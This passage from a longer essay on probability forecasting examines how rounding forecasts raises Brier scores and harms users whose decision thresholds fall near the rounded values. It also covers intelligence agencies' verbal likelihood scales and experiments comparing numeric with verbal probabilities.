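No method can judge the precision of a single forecast from its outcome. Suppose two people each give a 32.69% chance of drawing a red marble from an urn. One of them counted 17 red marbles among 52, and the other guessed. They get the same score whichever marble is drawn, and only a longer record of forecasts could reveal the difference.

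With a longer record, shuffling forecasts within each bin would be a more direct test than adding noise. Shuffling keeps the same forecasts but removes any relationship between them and the outcomes within the bin. The expected score stays the same if the differences within bins are unrelated to the outcomes. If they are informative, the score gets worse by twice the covariance of forecasts and outcomes within the bins. For the calibrated forecasts of 3%, 12% and 18%, shuffling would add 0.0076 to the Brier score, while merging them at 11% adds 0.0038. In a tournament, the shuffle would have to keep all forecasts on the same question together, because they share an outcome.

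## Who bears the loss: decisions and communication

Rounding a forecast matters to someone only if it changes what they do. A Brier score averages over many possible decisions, so a small increase can mean a slight loss for everyone or a serious loss for a few people.

Many decisions about risk are choices about whether to pay for protection against a possible loss. For example, a regional governor can evacuate a city at a cost C, which avoids a loss L if a hurricane strikes. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the rule for such cases. The expected loss without protection is the probability times L, so the governor should evacuate if the probability exceeds a threshold of C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss it avoids, she should act on any probability above 10%.

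### The Brier score as an average over users

If the avoided loss is 1, protection costs c, the user's threshold. Compared with someone who knows the outcome in advance, the user wastes c if she protects and the event doesn't happen. If she doesn't protect and the event happens, she loses 1 when she could have paid c, so she wastes 1 − c.

Now suppose that many users receive the same forecast f, and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Users with thresholds below f protect themselves. If the event doesn't happen, the average waste is

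∫₀ᶠ c dc = f²/2

If the event happens, the users with thresholds above f are caught without protection, and the average waste is

∫ᶠ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − f)²/2

where the integral runs from f to 1. In both cases the waste is half the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The Brier score is therefore twice the average waste over these users.

Schervish generalised this in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). Nearly every proper score is a weighted average of the losses at different thresholds, with weights that depend on the score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the weight at threshold c as 2 for the Brier score and 1/(c(1 − c)) for the logarithmic score. These weights equal the local penalties from the section on bin labels. The logarithmic score penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily because it gives more weight to users with thresholds there.

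Published versions of the result differ by a factor of two. Dimitriadis and colleagues double each user's loss, so the average loss equals the Brier score exactly. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the same equation without doubling the losses, although their own table of losses implies an average of half the Brier score.

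Palmer and Richardson cite a related result that Allan Murphy published in 1966. They measure a forecast's value to a user as the amount it saves her over relying on the base rate, divided by the amount perfect foresight would save her. They write that the average value over all thresholds equals the Brier skill score. This is true if one adds up all the users' savings, with the forecast and with perfect foresight, before dividing, but not if one averages each user's own share. For the calibrated forecaster who says 20% and 60%, the combined savings give the correct skill score of 0.156, while the average of the individual shares is 0.093. The skill score gives more weight to users with thresholds near the base rate, who have the most to gain from a forecast.

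### A 2% forecast issued as 10%

Suppose a calibrated forecaster would have said 2%, but she has to round it to 10% to fit her scale. The table shows how this affects users who each have 100 at stake.

| User's threshold | Response to 2% | Response to 10% | Rise in expected expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | protects | protects | 0 |
| 3% | does nothing | protects | 1 |
| 5% | does nothing | protects | 3 |
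| 9% | does nothing | protects | 7 |
| 20% | does nothing | does nothing | 0 |

The user with a threshold of 5% pays 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2. Users with thresholds below 2% or above 10% make the same decision as before, so they lose nothing. For everyone in between, the extra expense is the distance between the threshold and the true probability. Twice the average over all users is

2 × ∫ (c − 0.02) dc = 0.08² = 0.0064

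with the integral running from 0.02 to 0.10. This is the squared rounding error again.

Only 8% of users lose anything, but they lose an average of 4 per 100 at stake, which is 0.32 when averaged over all users. The user with a threshold of 9% does especially badly, because her expected expense rises from 2 to 9.

Small differences in probability matter in forecasting rare disasters. In *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, an Early Warning Project article about estimating the risk of mass atrocities, Friedman notes that the difference between 2% and 5% can have major implications for policy. Reporting 5% when the probability is 2% adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, but it doubles the expected expense of a user whose threshold for acting is 4%.

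The average assumes, for convenience, that thresholds are spread evenly and that every user has the same amount at stake. Flores and colleagues discuss a medical objection to the even spread, which Assel and others raised in 2017. Doctors deciding on a biopsy might consider thresholds from 5% to 20%, yet the Brier score also counts thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the plausible range. For the 2% forecast issued as 10%, the average loss over thresholds from 5% to 20% is 1.8 per 100 at stake, nearly six times the average over all thresholds. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) instead keeps the full range and gives more weight to the thresholds that matter most.

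### Which users a coarse scale affects

Rounding changes a user's decision only if her threshold lies between the original forecast and the rounded value. When calibrated forecasts of 3%, 12% and 18% all become 11%, users with thresholds below 3% or above 18% lose nothing. A user with a threshold of 11% loses the most. With the original forecasts, she would protect herself against the 12% and 18% events, and her protection and losses would cost an average of 8.3 per 100 at stake. With the merged forecast, the average cost is 11 whether she always protects herself or never does.

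The same pattern appears in every bin. Suppose a calibrated forecaster uses all values equally often and rounds to the midpoints of five equal bins. A user with a threshold of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% loses nothing, because these are the edges of the bins. A user whose threshold is at a midpoint loses an average of 0.5 per 100 at stake on each forecast, three times the average over all users.

A scale built around one known threshold can therefore be coarse without making its user worse off. Someone with a threshold of 5% needs only two values, one for probabilities below 5% and one for those above it. For the forecaster who uses all values equally often, this scale would worsen the Brier score from 0.167 to 0.238, even with the best labels. That is almost as bad as always forecasting the base rate, but the user would still make the same decisions.

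Each additional threshold requires another value. The two-value scale also stops working if the user's threshold changes. If protection becomes cheaper and her threshold falls to 3%, she can no longer tell a 1% risk, which she should accept, from a 4% risk, which she should protect against.

The Brier score can also understate the harm to someone with a single fixed threshold. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) proves that no fixed multiple of the added Brier score limits that person's loss. Suppose her threshold is 5%. If a 4% forecast becomes 6%, she loses 1 per 100 at stake and the expected Brier score rises by 0.0004. If a 4.5% forecast becomes 5.5%, she loses 0.5 per 100 and the expected score rises by 0.0001. Halving the rounding error halves her loss but cuts the added Brier score to a quarter.

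Rounding can harm some users even when it improves the average score. Beth, the overconfident forecaster in an earlier example, said 5% and 15% for events that happened 9% and 11% of the time. Merging her forecasts at 10% improved her Brier score by 0.0015. A user with a threshold of 6% benefits, because they had wrongly left themselves unprotected when Beth said 5%. But a user with a threshold of 10% had been making the right decision for both groups. They can no longer tell the groups apart, and lose an average of 0.5 per 100 at stake.

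Weather forecasts offer a practical example of a two-value scale. Palmer and Richardson compared a single high-resolution forecast, which predicts either that an event will happen or that it won't, with probabilities from an ensemble. The event was more than 5 mm of rain in a day in Europe during the summer of 2014. The single forecast was worse than the base rate for users with low or high thresholds, while the ensemble was useful to a much wider range of people. (The comparison isn't a pure test of rounding, because the two systems also ran different versions of the weather model.)

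A forecasting organisation can check who would lose by drawing a Murphy curve, as Dimitriadis and colleagues call it. The curve plots twice users' average loss against their threshold, and the area under it is the Brier score. In their comparison of solar-flare forecasts, the US forecast had a lower curve than the Korean one at every threshold, so it was the better choice for every user. Comparing the curves for the original and rounded forecasts would show which thresholds account for the loss from rounding. If the forecaster is calibrated, the curve for the rounded forecasts can never be lower than the curve for the originals.

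### The case for phrases

ODNI requires US intelligence analysts to express likelihood with one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
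| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

It strongly discourages mixing the two sets. Analysts may also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as the judgment's likelihood.

One purpose of a standard scale is to make writers and readers agree on what a phrase means. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author thought this meant "not too good", while Kennedy took it as favourable. On today's scale, the Joint Chiefs would have had to write "unlikely".

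A shared definition helps only if readers apply it. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from the meanings people already gave to phrases. Readers understood these better than the official scales of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. This supports choosing phrases and ranges by experiment, though a reader whose threshold for acting is 10% still can't tell whether to act on a "very unlikely" event.

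Phrases may also be easier for analysts to use. Some psychologists have argued that people naturally think about uncertainty in words, so giving a number is like speaking a second language. Analysts may prefer phrases for self-protection too, because someone who wrote "a fair chance" can later claim to have meant whatever turned out to be right. A scale with published ranges leaves less room for this, and a number leaves almost none.

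The most common objection to exact figures is that they suggest more knowledge than the analyst has. In 2007, the National Intelligence Council explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In a widely used textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

A user who acts only when the probability is above 65% would act on a forecast of 70% but not on one of 60%. The distinction is useful to her only if events given 70% happen more often than events given 60%, which past forecasts and their outcomes can show. The tournament results suggest that many forecasters can make such distinctions (see "Rounding tests on geopolitical forecasts"). But accurate numbers could still do harm if readers trusted them too much, and a record of forecasts and outcomes can't show whether that happens.

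American agencies have changed their policies on numerical probabilities more than once. According to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976 that put percentages in two of its main product lines. By 2015, the agency did not condone using percentages to express likelihood, and its guidance gave analysts a list of 34 terms instead.

### How readers respond to numbers

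Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numeric probabilities make decision-makers overconfident. They wrote fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid to local forces, each in a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. Half the readers, chosen at random, saw probabilities as phrases from a seven-level scale, and the others saw percentages. Readers then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported acting and waiting for more information.

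The main groups were 208 national security officials (mostly senior military officers) and 1,458 people recruited online. Another 199 officials read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue.

| Group | Proposals | Change in support for acting when readers saw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | all | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 1,458 online readers | all | −0.45 |
| 199 officials | neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 |

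Numerical probabilities did not make readers more willing to act or cause them to react more strongly to good or bad odds. They made readers more willing to wait, with support for delay among the 199 officials rising from 3.14 to 4.11. These results are evidence against the fear that numbers encourage rash decisions, at least on hypothetical proposals.

It is less clear that numbers made readers more careful. The largest change came from one proposal, the neutral hostage rescue, which also produced a large effect in the other two groups. The phrases and the numbers also may not have described the same risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser converted each phrase to roughly the middle of its range, so an "unlikely" risk of killing civilians became 35%. But in an earlier review of how people interpret such phrases, which the researchers use elsewhere in the study, people took "unlikely" to mean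 16% on average.

The chance of success also differed. The rescue would succeed only if the hostages were in the suspected building ("likely" or 65%) and the soldiers could then free them ("very likely" or 80%). Multiplying the numbers gives a 52% chance of success, while the review's average meanings for the phrases, 69% and 85%, give 59%. Readers who saw numbers may therefore have been more cautious simply because their plan was riskier.

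The experiment also did not test fine distinctions. It used only as many different numbers as phrases, so readers compared "likely" with 65% and did not have to decide whether 63% was more trustworthy than 65%. To test whether extra digits create an illusion of rigour, an experiment would have to give some readers rounded numbers and others unrounded ones.

### Judging on a coarse scale

A coarse scale may also change the judgment itself, an effect that rounding finished forecasts can't measure. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in a second experiment, with the same 208 officials and another 1,561 people online. Each person judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Thirty were about facts and five about the future. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer with percentages or with one of seven phrases, and collected 61,901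 estimates.

People who answered in numbers had worse Brier scores, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the online group. This seems to contradict the finding that rounding tournament forecasts to seven values usually made them less accurate.

The scoring method explains much of the apparent conflict. To compare the two groups on equal terms, the researchers sorted the numerical answers into the seven phrases' ranges. For each question, they then replaced every answer, whether a number or a phrase, with the average of the numerical answers in its range. The numerical group's finer distinctions therefore could not affect its scores. The experiment shows that people placed their answers in different parts of the scale depending on whether they had to respond with numbers or phrases, but it doesn't show whether the unrounded numbers were more or less accurate than the phrases.

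The numerical group gave more extreme answers. Officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 when they used phrases. In the online group, the averages were 29 and 22. In the researchers' statistical model, more extreme numerical answers were less accurate, and this accounted for the whole gap in accuracy between the groups.

One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure might start from 100% and come down to 95%, but on the phrase scale might choose "very likely", which covers much lower probabilities. Another is that people did not use the phrases as the researchers intended. If they saved "remote" for risks of 1% or 2%, they would have chosen it less often than its official range of 0–14% implies, and their answers would look more moderate than they meant.

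The researchers checked this by changing the value of each phrase.

| Values given to the phrases | Officials' scores worse with numbers by | Online group's scores worse with numbers by |
|---|---|---|
| Average numerical answer for each question | 14% | 11% |
| Midpoints of seven equal ranges | 11% | 10% |
| ODNI's ranges | 8% | 5% |
| Average meanings from the earlier review | 6% | 4% |

The difference was statistically significant under all these methods, but more than half of it disappeared when the phrases had their ordinary meanings. The size of the benefit from phrases is therefore quite uncertain.

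The gap was also concentrated among the least accurate people. Leaving out the worst quarter of each group reduced it from 14% to 5% for officials and from 11% to 3% online. There was no significant difference among people with better-than-median scores. Similarly, in the tournament, a coarse scale did the least harm to the least skilled forecasters.

Phrases may not be the best way to reduce overconfidence. An organisation could collect numbers and move them all slightly towards 50%, which corrects the same error without merging any forecasts. It could also train its analysts. An hour of training markedly reduced overconfidence in the Good Judgment Project. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

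Professional analysts may not need a correction for overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014) found that the analysts behind a large set of Canadian intelligence forecasts were underconfident on the whole. A scale that led those analysts to give more moderate answers would have made their forecasts worse.
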